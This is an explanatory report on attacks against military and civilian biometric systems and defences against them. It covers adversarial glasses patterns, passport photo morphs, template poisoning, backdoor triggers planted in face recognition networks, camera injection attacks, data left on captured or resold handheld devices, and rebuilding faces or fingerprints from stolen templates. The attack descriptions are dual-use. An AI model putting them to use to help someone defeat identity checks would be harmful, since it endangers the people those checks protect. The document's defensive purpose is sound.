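The first row starts at 100 per cent because the test used only pairs that the system had judged correctly. Recompression prevented over a third of the successful attacks and barely reduced accuracy, which makes it a sensible addition to a system that cannot be retrained. But Mahmoudifar computed the attacks without taking the filters into account. An attacker who expects recompression can compute changes that survive it, so such an attacker's success rate may be much closer to 66 per cent. Filters also do little against a large printed pattern, because a blur strong enough to remove the pattern would also remove much of the face.

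Detectors are designed to recognise altered images and reject them. Like detectors for masks and false fingers, they sometimes reject genuine users, and most of their alarms will be false. Some systems reduce the harm by cleaning only the flagged images and then matching them as usual, so that a false alarm does not automatically turn somebody away. Detectors have a poor record against informed attackers. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published detection methods and bypassed all of them by computing images that misled both the classifier and the detector. Those methods protected general image classifiers, but a face system with a detector in front of it has the same weakness.

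A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the decision. In the linear example, the score can move by at most 10,000 × 0.001 × ε, or 10ε. A stranger who scores 0.10 needs another 0.25 to reach the threshold, so no attack with ε below 0.025 can succeed, however much the attacker knows. Real networks are too complicated for an exact answer, so researchers either calculate a cautious estimate or add random noise to many copies of the image and combine the results. The noise method gives a guarantee with a small, known chance of being wrong.

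Certified bounds are the only one of these defences that an informed attacker cannot undermine, but the added noise hides detail that distinguishes one person from another, and running the network on many copies of the image may take too long on a handheld. Most bounds also cover only slight changes spread over the whole image. Patterned glasses change a few hundred pixels by far more than such a bound allows, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

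At a staffed gate, the guard can do more against these patterns than any technical defence. Guards can ask people to take off glasses, masks and stickers, or to wipe off paint, before the camera takes its picture. They can also ask for a fingerprint, which a pattern computed for the face does not affect. Unattended cameras, and systems that accept images from elsewhere, need the technical defences most.

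### GARD and the search for general defences

From about 2020 to 2024, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD*, most existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the agency wanted defences against broad categories of attack, as well as more realistic testing. The researchers, from companies such as IBM and Google and from the University of Chicago, released a testbed called Armory, a set of software tools called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and teaching examples of defences.

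In March 2024, a DARPA official announced that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme's last year and nothing after that. DARPA's public summary gives no success rates or figures for lost accuracy. The programme's image collection of physical patterns concerns software that finds objects in a scene, not software that recognises people. Armies can therefore use GARD's tools to test a face matcher, but the programme has produced no public evidence that any defence protects one.

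### Has anyone attacked a fielded military device this way?

There is no publicly documented case of an adversarial example defeating a fielded military biometric device. The closest recorded case is an exercise against a civilian product. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes how a team from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, used a physical pattern to make a commercial face identification service misidentify someone. The team combined the pattern with conventional hacking techniques, such as using valid accounts.

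DARPA takes a similar view of military AI in general. According to its *SABER*, attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and researchers usually test them under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. DARPA concludes that the risk is largely unknown, not that it is small. The absence of reported evasion is little reassurance, because nobody notices a missed match.

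In DARPA's SABER programme, a team will attack military AI systems under realistic conditions to test them. Bastian (2025) presented the programme to prospective contractors in March 2025, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. One of them, Kitware (2026), announced in May 2026 a two-year, $4 million contract that includes taking part in field tests. Those tests concern ground and air systems, and DARPA's description of the programme does not mention biometric devices.

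## Corrupted enrolment records, watchlists and training data

A careful soldier with an accurate matcher can still get the wrong answer if someone has already corrupted the stored record, the watchlist or the model. Unlike an adversarial example, this corruption can happen months before the encounter, in a passport office or at a software supplier, and the person who benefits may not need a disguise at the gate. Police have caught people using blended passport photographs, which are one form of such corruption, but the evidence on corrupted templates and models comes from laboratories.

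### One photograph for two people

A morph is a face image blended from two people so that both can match it. In the usual fraud, an accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport with the blended photograph. The authority finds nothing wrong and issues a genuine passport, which both people can use. A wanted man could show it at a checkpoint and pass a check of his face against the photograph. Two contractors could share a base pass in the same way, even if the base had barred one of them.

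The cosine scores that face matchers use show why this works. Two strangers' vectors lie roughly at right angles. An ideal morph would have a vector m halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each. Suppose a live photograph p of the wanted man scores 0.65 against an honest passport picture of him and 0 against his accomplice's. Then

cos(p, m) = (0.65 + 0) / √2 ≈ 0.46

That clears the ArcFace threshold of 0.36, and the accomplice gets the same score. Blending in a third person would lower the score to 0.65/√3, or about 0.38, which would barely pass.

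Real morphs don't fall exactly halfway, but the example also suggests why better matchers help so little. If a better network raised the wanted man's score against his own photo from 0.65 to 0.80, his score against the morph would also rise, to 0.57. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that leading developers have cut their miss rates markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs has improved little, if at all. A stricter threshold would stop some morphs but also turn away genuine travellers with old photographs.

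People are not much better at spotting morphs. A blend of a man and a woman would make an alert official suspicious, but a blend of two men of similar age and race looks like an ordinary stranger. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of equal blends as pictures of the fraudster. Teaching them about morphs improved their performance by only 10 per cent. David Robertson, the psychologist who presented the study, recommends giving front-line roles to people with a natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces.

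### Detection with and without a live photograph

A passport clerk usually has only the suspect photograph, so detection software looks in it for traces of blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or odd edges around the irises and nostrils. According to NIST, this software can catch 100 per cent of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine photographs, but only if its training data included morphs from the same blending program. With an unfamiliar program, the detection rate can fall well below 40 per cent. Detectors of false eyes and fingers have the same weakness. A fraudster can make a morph even harder to detect by retouching it, or by printing and scanning it.

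A border guard can also take a live photograph and compare the two. Detectors that use both pictures caught between 72 and 90 per cent of morphs in the best cases, and their results varied less from one blending program to another. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that these detectors usually build on face recognition, so they can compare identities and do not depend on traces in one image. In the example above, a score of 0.46 would be suspicious because a genuine pair gives about 0.65, but ten years of ageing can also lower a genuine pair's score.

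Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, 10 of them with morphs, and has a trusted photograph of each applicant. A detector that catches 72 per cent of morphs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine photographs would raise about 107 alarms, about 7 of them for morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH* ranks detectors at a false detection rate of 0.3 per cent, which would reduce the false alarms to about 30, but the detector would also miss more morphs. In May 2026, Mei Ngan of NIST suggested running such software behind the scenes and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

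An agency with a gallery of earlier photographs can search it for further evidence of morphing. When someone renews a document with an unaltered photograph, the search should return that person's earlier photographs with very high scores. A morph tends to return one or both of the blended people with high but reduced scores. A new applicant should not closely resemble anyone in the gallery, so a fairly strong match to another person's record is a reason to check the application further. The method fails if neither blended person is in the gallery, and the agency has to work out what counts as a reduced score for its own software and photographs.

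If a detector flags a traveller, Ngan and Grother advise taking a second, better live photograph. The two live pictures should match strongly. If the document is recent and its picture still scores much lower than usual against the better photograph, the document picture is more likely to be a morph. Officers can also compare the traveller's fingerprints or irises with those stored in some passports, which officials often collect in person. A checkpoint with a fingerprint scanner could check fingerprints quickly if it has permission to read that part of the passport's chip.

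### Live capture at enrolment

If an official takes the photograph, the applicant cannot submit a morphed one. Ngan says the most effective defence is to keep morphs out of the system. In 2020, Germany adopted a law requiring applicants to have the picture taken at the passport office or sent digitally by a photographer, according to Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks*. German municipalities have since installed kiosks that check for false faces and fingerprints, as Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* describes. An unattended kiosk needs these checks because somebody could hold up a tablet showing a morph.

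Live capture cannot correct the photographs in passports issued before it began, or in those from countries that still accept applicants' own pictures. A corrupt official could also replace a live photograph after it is taken, and the photograph does not prove that the person gave their real name.

Soldiers who enrol people with a handheld device already photograph them live, so morphs are a small risk there. The risk is greater for contractors' and visitors' passes if the base accepts photographs by email. Taking a new picture at the gate office would remove most of that risk and add a minute's work per person.

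### Morphs found in real use

Ngan and Grother cite a 2018 case in which activists got a photomontage into a passport. Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets* reports that by 2021, Slovenian police had seen more than 40 cases in which a professional service obtained Slovenian passports for Albanians who wanted to travel to Canada.

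Counts of passports found with morphed photos differ widely. Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe have found over 1,000. But Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that when iMARS, a European research project, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries, about half had never found one and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye. The surveyed agencies had therefore found about 50 at most. A few agencies outside the survey may account for most of the cases, or the counts may cover different periods. NIST considers the true number unknown, and the statistics leave out morphs that go undetected.

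Australia has probably received morphed face photos through a visa app that asks applicants to photograph themselves. *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* (Prince) describes submissions in which different travellers' features appeared in the middle of the same man's head, above the same yellow shirt. The Department of Home Affairs could not confirm that these were morphs because it lacked the original pictures. It suspects that travel and immigration agents were responsible for most breaches of the app's rule that photos be taken live, and that the blending helped pictures pass the quality check as well as the face match. The known cases look more like immigration fraud than attempts to enter military bases, but the same document would work for either purpose.

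### Templates that absorb an attacker's face

Some systems update a person's template automatically, because faces age and people grow beards. When the matcher accepts a new photograph, the software adds it to the template. An attacker who gets a few altered photographs accepted can move the template towards their own face.

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto et al., 2019) simulated this attack on photographs of 400 people, half playing attackers and half victims. The attacker can stand in front of the camera and has one picture of the victim, but has no direct access to the database. The attacker wears glasses with a computed pattern that moves their vector just far enough towards the victim's to be accepted. The system then updates the victim's template, moving it slightly closer to the attacker's vector. The next pair of glasses can therefore alter the attacker's vector less, and eventually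 the attacker is accepted without glasses.

The speed of the attack depends on how the system compares a new photograph with the stored ones. Faces can be pictured as points on a line, with the victim's ten stored photographs at 0, the attacker at 1.5 and an acceptance distance of 1. If the system measures distance from the closest stored photograph, one altered picture at 1 is enough, because the attacker is then 0.5 away. If it measures from the average, that picture moves the average only to about 0.09. The attacker has to bring the average to 0.5, which takes seven pictures, each placed as close to the attacker as the system will accept at that point.

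The simulation produced the same pattern. The table shows the share of 1,000 attacker-victim pairs in which the system came to accept more than half of the attacker's ordinary photographs, without glasses. The ranges cover three face recognition networks.

| What the system compares a new photograph with | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the stored photographs | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
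| Closest stored photograph | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Boundary learned from the stored photographs | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Giving recent photographs more weight made the average easier to move and raised the success rate after three attempts to between 55 and 86 per cent. The system hardly ever rejected victims more often than before, so they would have had little reason to complain. The system tested in earlier work by other researchers soon began to reject victims, because it started with fewer photographs and discarded old ones.

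These figures assume that the attacker has a copy of the target's network. When the attacker used a different network as a stand-in, the success rate after ten attempts fell to between 5 and 30 per cent. The tests also used photographs with the glasses added digitally, and printing, lighting and movement would probably make a real pair less effective. Even so, a 5 per cent success rate is high for an attack that gives lasting access.

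As a countermeasure, Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking the direction of successive updates. If c is the centre of the victim's template and x₁ and x₂ are two new photographs, the system calculates the cosine between c − x₁ and c − x₂. A high cosine suggests poisoning, because poisoned updates all point towards the attacker while legitimate updates tend to scatter. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, the error rate was between about 5 and 8 per cent, depending on the network. It rose to 11 to 15 per cent for sequences in which the victim wore glasses, because sunglasses shift a face consistently in one direction.

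In the system that used the average, over 99 per cent of attacks triggered the check at the second attempt, when the system still accepted fewer than 6 per cent of the attacker's ordinary photographs. With the closest-photograph rule, many attackers would have succeeded before there was a second update to compare. The test also used unbroken runs of poisoned updates. At a real gate the victim may pass between the attacker's visits, so the software should compare each update with several earlier ones.

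False alarms do little harm here, since the system can let the person in without updating the template. An army can more simply switch off automatic updates and take a new supervised photograph every few years.

### Backdoors in trained models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model during training. It stays inactive until a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, appears in the input. In a simple version, the attacker adds the sunglasses to some of the training pictures and labels them all as one person. The model learns to recognise faces as usual, but also learns to identify people wearing the sunglasses as that person.

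An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal a backdoor, because its pictures almost never contain the trigger. If 10 pictures out of 10,000 contained it, the backdoor would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, trained networks with backdoors that responded to hats, masks, bow ties, sunglasses or false moustaches. On average, the networks identified 98 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly but misidentified 99 per cent of pictures with the trigger. A high NIST ranking is therefore no evidence that a product is free of backdoors.

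*Facial-recognition technologies can carry cybersecurity, AI vulnerabilities* (Daigle, 2020) reports the US Army Research Office's concern that someone could corrupt the large data sets used in face recognition, so that the software misidentifies a bystander or lets a wanted person escape. The office funded a team at Duke University whose tool searched a model for a backdoor trigger's target, position and appearance. One team member expected that it would then be fairly easy to remove the backdoor by retraining the model to ignore the trigger.

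That was too optimistic. IARPA began TrojAI, a programme on backdoors, in 2020. In its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance. Retraining and similar methods reduce the danger but may not remove it entirely.

TrojAI developed two main ways to find backdoors in finished models. The first looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. It is fast and works best on small models for which the tester has clean examples to compare, but the traces are too faint in large models. The second, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's answers to find a pattern that would produce the suspicious answer. It takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's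 competitions.

Raj and colleagues used trigger inversion and then searched a catalogue of real accessories for the object most like the computed pattern. The accessory's true type and colour were among the top five candidates for 74 per cent of the networks, compared with 56 per cent when they tried every object. The advantage was larger when the trigger combined two objects. For 80 per cent of these networks, their method found a combination that worked on more than 80 per cent of pictures, while trying everything did so for 10 per cent.

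Deciding whether a network had a backdoor was harder. In a test with 10 clean and 10 backdoored networks, the method detected 94 per cent of the backdoors but also flagged half of the clean networks. If one in 20 of the models offered to an army had a backdoor, only about 9 per cent of the flagged models would actually have one. The researchers think many of the false alarms reflect real weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues also found such "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data. An attacker could exploit these too, so a buyer has reason to reject a flagged model even if its supplier is honest.

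These networks chose from a fixed list of people, whereas a matcher at a gate has to deal with people who were not in its training data. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study by the defence company Thales and French academic researchers, tested complete systems that can do this. In the attack, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it later can match the insider's record. The study tried 15 attack scenarios on 20 combinations of software and found that one backdoored model was enough to compromise a whole system, whether that model was the matcher, the one that finds faces in a picture or the one that checks for fakes.

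Supervised enrolment with no hats, glasses or heavy make-up would prevent attacks that need an insider's record. A backdoor in PAD software may not need an insider. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes how poisoned training data can make such software accept chosen fakes as live faces, which would let an attacker use a photograph of an honestly enrolled employee.

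Other researchers try to clean the pictures. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) had five models that interpret images and text vote on whether each picture contained a trigger, then altered the flagged pictures to cancel it. They report detecting and correcting 100 per cent of poisoned pictures in three public data sets, with no loss of accuracy on clean ones. Voting helps if the models make different mistakes. If each model were independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, a majority would be wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. But models trained on similar data tend to make some of the same mistakes, and an attacker who knows about the vote can look for a trigger that most of them miss. The method needs to be tested again under those conditions.

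The researchers backdoored all the face networks in these experiments themselves, so the success rates measure what an attacker could do with access to training, not how often attackers have had it. Many developers unintentionally provide that access when they download public photographs, start from open models or rent outside computers for training. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any one organisation to check all such material. The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning among the ways military biometrics could fail.

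Buying a commercial product does not avoid the problem, because the vendor may have started from the same open model. An army will need contracts that oblige the supplier to say where each model and data set came from. It can also keep a fingerprint check that runs on separate software, so that corrupting the face model is not enough to get someone through the gate.

### Wrong, duplicate and planted watchlist entries

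A watchlist entry links a person's biometric data to a name and an instruction, such as to detain the person. The biometric match can be correct even when the name or instruction is wrong. A tired operator may save one man's fingerprints under the name of the next man in the queue. A corrupt officer may add a rival to the watchlist or remove a friend from it. Armed forces publish little about such cases, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

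Duplicates are the easiest fault to find with biometrics. If one person has two entries under different names, an analyst may clear one and leave the other, and soldiers will keep detaining the person. To find duplicates, the owner of the list can compare every record with every other. For N records, that takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 800 million for a list of 40,000. At an FMR of one in a million, this would produce about 800 false pairs for examiners to review. For the 13 million identities in ABIS, even an FMR of one in 4.3 billion would produce about 20,000 false pairs. Using several fingers or both irises would greatly reduce the number.

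Searching the gallery before adding each new record is easier. Ngan and Grother suggest this duplicate check as one safeguard for passport applications, and it would also reveal a barred worker who reapplies under a new name. A person has to judge whether two records with the same name but different fingerprints belong to two people or to one person whose prints an operator mixed up.

A biometric search cannot expose a planted entry that contains the victim's real fingerprints. An auditor has to find out who added and approved it, and on what evidence. Requiring two people to approve each addition or deletion, and keeping a log that neither can edit, would make planting harder. Auditors can then trace a random sample of entries back to the evidence. If 1 per cent of a list's entries had no proper basis, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

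Auditors cannot find deleted entries by sampling, so they also have to compare each copy of the list with the master version. A checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, shows whether the two are identical. Such a comparison should have exposed the missing records on US Central Command's regional server before the server went into use. Volunteers with test entries can then walk through a checkpoint to confirm that the device finds their entries.

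When forces share a watchlist, they also share its errors. After analysts clear a person, handhelds can still mark that person for detention until the next update, and an allied force that copied the entry into its own system may keep it for years. Each entry therefore needs a label showing who created it, and the creator needs a record of everyone who received it, so that a correction can reach them all.

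## Tampered and captured devices

A log that nobody can edit protects the master copy of a watchlist, but not the copy on a lost handheld. Whoever controls a device can read its records, feed it a picture that its camera never took, or change the result it displays. If the link to the central database has no encryption or authentication, an attacker who controls only that link can record a person's search and resend it later, or change a reply of "match" to "no match" before it reaches the checkpoint. Someone who captures a device with a working login may also be able to search the central database or enrol people under false names.

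Almost all the public evidence on military devices is about stolen or abandoned records. Most of what outsiders know about false images comes from civilian systems.

### Images that bypass the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a false image or recording into the system. Suppose a base lets contractors apply for a pass through a phone app that asks for a short face video. The app gets the video from the phone's operating system, which an applicant can alter to supply a file instead of video from the camera.

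PAD hardware at the sensor, such as a depth sensor or an infrared lamp, does not detect an injection attack because it examines only what is in front of the lens, which may be an empty room. Software PAD does examine the injected recording, but it looks for traces of a physical fake. A stolen video of a real employee has no such traces because it shows a living face. The software would correctly classify the face as live, and the system would admit the wrong person.

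Printing, lighting and distance also do not degrade an injected image, so an adversarial pattern in it keeps its full strength. Similarly, an injected voice clone has none of the hum or echo that a loudspeaker would add.

ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a case from China. Starting in 2018, two people bought photographs of strangers' faces on the black market and used software to animate them so that the eyes blinked. They fed the videos to a local government's tax service through altered phones. MITRE puts the proceeds of the fraud at $77 million.

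Injection is much harder when a soldier takes the photograph with an army handheld, because the attacker would have to tamper with the device or the link beforehand. Remote applications are more exposed because the attacker owns the phone. Unattended gates are also more exposed if visitors can reach the camera's cable.

### Defences behind the sensor

With signed capture, the camera vouches for each picture. The server first sends the device a random number. A chip in the camera then computes a hash, a short code that depends on every pixel, and signs it with a secret key:

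signature = Sign(secret key, Hash(image, random number, time))

The server checks the signature with the matching public key. Altering one pixel changes the hash, so the signature is no longer valid. The server can detect a replayed picture because it carries an old random number. An attacker without the secret key cannot sign a file of their own.

The camera or a chip wired to it has to sign the picture, because an app that signs whatever the operating system gives it will also sign an injected file. Cropping or compressing a signed picture breaks the signature, so the device has to do that work in its protected part or send the original, which takes longer over a weak link. Signed capture does not replace PAD, because the camera will also sign a picture of a mask.

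Device attestation lets a server check a device's software. As the device starts up, a protected chip records a hash of each program before it runs, then signs the list. The server compares the list with the approved versions and rejects any device that differs. This detects an altered operating system, but not an attack that exploits a flaw in approved software after start-up. It also doesn't detect a swapped camera unless the device verifies its parts.

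Both methods fail if the attacker can copy the secret key. Secure hardware, either a separate chip or an isolated part of the processor, does the signing and never releases the signing key. It can also hold the key to the encrypted storage until the soldier enters a PIN. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, and a thief who could try 1,000 a second would try them all in about 17 minutes. If the hardware erases the storage key after ten wrong attempts, the thief's chance of guessing a random PIN is one in 100,000. None of this helps if the enemy takes the device while it is unlocked. The device therefore needs to lock itself after a short time, although soldiers will find it annoying to unlock it repeatedly while wearing gloves and dealing with a queue of cars.

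Some systems must accept images from devices the army does not control. For these, injection-detection software looks for signs that a video did not come from a real camera, such as an unknown camera driver or image noise that does not match the phone model. Some apps also flash random colours on the screen and check that the face reflects them in the right order. Four colours and eight flashes give 4^8 = 65,536 possible sequences, so a video made in advance will almost never match. Software that generates the false face live may be able to imitate the reflections, and bright sunlight can hide them on an honest user's face. Laboratories can now test such detectors at the levels set by a European specification, CEN/TS 18099.

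When a unit loses a device, the central system should cancel the device's login at once. The device still holds a copy of the watchlist, and a remote erase command cannot reach it without a signal. An army can set the list to become unreadable if the device has not contacted the server within, say, three days. A patrol out of contact for a week would then lose its watchlist, so the limit has to suit the mission.

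### Ordinary phones and sealed kits

An ordinary phone with an app such as Identifi gives an attacker more ways to break in than a special-purpose kit. The phone runs other apps, it stays connected to public networks, and anybody can buy the same model and practise attacking it. A sealed kit can have fewer connections and one known camera.

Good phones also have protections that older kits lacked, including secure hardware, attestation and regular security updates. Since Android 10 came out in 2019, Google has required encryption on every phone launched with that version or a later one. But a cheap phone may have weaker secure hardware, and its maker may stop issuing updates while the army is still using it. An army that wants the benefits should choose a few models, lock them to approved apps and refuse connections from any phone that fails attestation.

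The risk of tampering depends more on who holds the phone than on its model. A soldier using an army phone has no reason to fool its checks, but an applicant may have altered their own phone. Taking the applicant's photograph at the gate avoids this risk, as it does with morphed photographs.

### Six devices from an online auction

The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, found out how well the sealed kits protected their contents. Matthias Marx and other members looked into American biometric devices after hearing that the Taliban had obtained some, and found several for sale at an online auction house. They bought four SEEK IIs and two HIIDE 5s.

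*CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022), the club's account, calls the technical analysis "downright boring". None of the devices had encrypted storage, and the only barrier was a well-documented standard password. The records were in standard formats in an ordinary database, and the researchers exported all of it with little effort.

One device held the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people, mostly Afghans and Iraqis. It was last used in mid-2012, somewhere between Kabul and Kandahar. The researchers also found the names and biometric data of two US military personnel, and GPS coordinates of places where units had used the devices. The New York Times, which reviewed the database of 2,632 people, reported that it included wanted people but also people who appeared to have worked with the US government or merely passed through a checkpoint.

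That device had gone out of use nine years before the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Texas surplus dealer who sold it told the New York Times that his company had bought it at an auction of government equipment. The case is therefore evidence of careless disposal, not of what the Taliban captured. But it shows that anyone who captured a device in the same condition could easily have read its data.

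The club reported the problem to the manufacturer, now called HID Global, and to the Pentagon and the German armed forces. According to linus, the Germans acknowledged receipt, the Pentagon referred the club to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer did nothing. Two and a half months later, the researchers ordered another device online.

The CCC concludes that nobody can secure a biometric database permanently and that collecting such data centrally in bulk is always a bad idea. Encryption, a password unique to each device, or a proper wipe before sale could have prevented this leak. But the club's broader warning has some merit, because fingerprints last a lifetime and a gallery must stay secret for as long as the people in it are in danger.

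### What the Taliban obtained in 2021

In August 2021, The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized HIIDE devices during their offensive. Its sources were an official of Joint Special Operations Command and three former members of the US military. All four worried that the Taliban could use the data to identify Afghans who had helped coalition forces, but it was unclear how much of the American database the seizures had exposed. The Pentagon had retired HIIDE in 2015, so the seized devices may have been old units left in the country, or the sources may have used "HIIDE" loosely for any handheld biometric device.

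The fear was reasonable given how HIIDE stored its records. Brookings' *The enduring risks posed by biometric identification systems* explains that the military kept the data below the threshold for mandatory classification and encryption so that soldiers could easily enter and combine records. This also left few obstacles for an enemy who captured the device.

Besides handhelds, the Taliban gained identity and payroll systems that foreign governments left behind, which held iris scans, fingerprints, home addresses and the names of relatives. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* concludes that the Taliban "may have already used the data in some cases". In Input's *Taliban utilizes leftover biometric data to monitor Afghans*, a person whom the Taliban checked recalls being lucky that "they did not get a match". This suggests that the Taliban were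 running biometric searches, but it does not show whose records they were searching. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* says it is far from clear that they could access the data at all.

According to Brookings, the Taliban had already used the Afghan government's own biometric system in 2016 to identify members of the security forces on hijacked buses. None of these reports, however, documents a case of the Taliban using a record from a captured American handheld to find someone. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* describes people who were still moving between the homes of friends and relatives in 2022 for fear of being traced through their data.

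Losing the payroll records was probably more dangerous than losing the handhelds. The records listed each recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and the two tribal elders who had vouched for him. Encrypting the handhelds would not have protected those records, and a new government may inherit the passwords and the staff along with the computers. A force that might have to leave quickly can keep its galleries encrypted and decide in advance who will destroy the keys. Destroying them takes seconds and makes every copy unreadable.

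### The Pentagon's rules on encryption and disposal

The DoD Inspector General examined the handhelds used overseas in 2023 and found that the services tracked them well, using serial numbers and signed receipts, but protected their data less consistently. Staff at US Army Central and at Special Operations Command Europe said that their devices had no encryption. Army staff said that most SEEK IIs could encrypt data, but that HIIDE and the 2015 version of SEEK II could not. All four of the CCC's SEEK IIs had unencrypted storage, so either the club happened to buy versions that could not encrypt data or units had not switched the encryption on.

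A Pentagon memorandum of July 2007 required encryption of non-public data on mobile devices. The device holding data on 2,632 people was in use five years later. The inspectors attributed such gaps to the department's biometrics directive, 8521.01E, which did not specify whether a biometric handheld counts as a mobile device.

Disposal had a similar gap. General rules require units to overwrite, demagnetise or destroy hard drives before the drives leave the department's control. But units did not have to certify this to the Defense Logistics Agency, which disposes of surplus equipment, and the agency's staff said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to check. Some commands used the agency's certificate and one used its own form. The services may also dispose of devices without the agency. Even a signed certificate may not show that the data was erased if it omits the method, because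 demagnetising erases a magnetic disk but not the flash memory common in handhelds.

The inspectors left out the systems that control access to bases, so their findings do not show whether the records at American gates are any safer.

They recommended adding three things to the directive: standards for encrypting and protecting data on the devices, a requirement to wipe devices before disposal, and a requirement to keep records of the wiping. Officials agreed and expected to publish a new version by the end of 2024. Section 1523 of the annual defence act, U.S. Congress' *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024), then required the same three changes within 180 days. The act became law on 23 December 2024, so the deadline was 21 June 2025.

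The Pentagon missed the deadline for updating its biometrics directive. On 16 April 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the update was still unpublished. The Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, officially lists its directives in *DoW Issuances*. That list includes changes made as late as June 2026 but still shows the biometrics directive of January 2016, last amended in October 2018.

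The Army has since issued its own regulation, 25-99, which took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Zavada's announcement, *Biometric Program and DoD Biometric Data Management* (2026), it covers the collection, storage and sharing of biometric data and the security of the central repository. The announcement does not mention encrypting handhelds or wiping them before disposal, and the Army makes the regulation available only to holders of a military access card, so outsiders cannot tell whether it closes either gap. An army that buys such devices can put all three requirements into its contracts and procedures without waiting for a directive.

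### Rebuilding a face or fingerprint from a template

The CCC's devices stored the actual photographs and fingerprint images. A thief who finds only templates has to do more work, but can often rebuild a usable image from them.

For a face, the attacker trains a second neural network to reverse the matcher. If f turns an image x into a template, the attacker runs many photographs of other people through f and trains a network g so that g(f(x)) looks as much like x as possible. Given a stolen template, g then produces a face. The attacker can do this without knowing how f works, as long as they can run it, which they can if the matcher is on sale or in a captured device.

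Researchers measure how well an image rebuilt from a stolen template works by comparing it with either the recording that produced the template or a different recording of the same person. Only the first comparison matters to an attacker who wants to fool the system the template was stolen from. The second shows whether the image would work elsewhere, such as at another base where the victim has enrolled separately.

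Guangcan Mai and colleagues tested this on faces in 2018. Kanishka Wijewardena and colleagues at Michigan State University tested it on fingerprints in 2022, using both a traditional list of minutiae and a vector from a neural network as templates.

| Stolen template | Matcher that judged the rebuilt image | FMR | Matches the original recording | Matches another recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face vector | Face network | 0.1% | 95.2% | 58.1% |
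| Fingerprint minutiae | Commercial product | 0.01% | about 100% | 98.3% |
| Fingerprint vector | The same neural network | 0.01% | 86.0% | 68.1% |
| Fingerprint vector | Commercial product | 0.01% | under 1% | under 1% |

The minutiae result is the most worrying for armed forces. Different manufacturers' matchers all compare minutiae, which is why forces exchange them in standard formats, so a print rebuilt from one product's template can fool another product. A vector is usable mainly by the network that produced it, and a print rebuilt from one almost never fooled the commercial matcher. The face study dates from 2018 and used a threshold that is lenient for a large search, but image generators have improved greatly since then.

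These rates are for digital images. To use one, an attacker has to inject it or turn it into a physical fake that gets past PAD. Researchers at the Idiap institute in Switzerland have shown rebuilt faces to cameras on screens and as prints, so physical fakes are feasible where PAD is weak or absent.

### Template protection

Websites store a hash of each password, so that a thief cannot read the password itself. This does not work for fingers and faces. A user types exactly the same password every time, but two recordings of the same finger always differ slightly, so their hashes would be completely different.

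The international standard ISO/IEC 24745, last revised in 2022, sets out what a protected template should achieve. Nobody should be able to recover the original feature from the template (irreversibility). If a template is stolen, its owner should be able to cancel it and issue a different one from the same finger or face (renewability). Nobody should be able to tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person (unlinkability).

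A secret rotation of the template shows how this can work. Rotating every vector in a gallery by the same amount R leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the cosine scores stay the same:

(Ra) · (Rb) = a · b

If each template has two numbers, a quarter turn changes (3, 4) into (−4, 3) and (4, 3) into (−3, 4). The two templates still score 0.96 against each other. If another database stores the first face unrotated as (3, 4), that record scores 0 against (−4, 3), although both come from the same photograph. After a theft, the owner can choose a new rotation and reissue the whole gallery.

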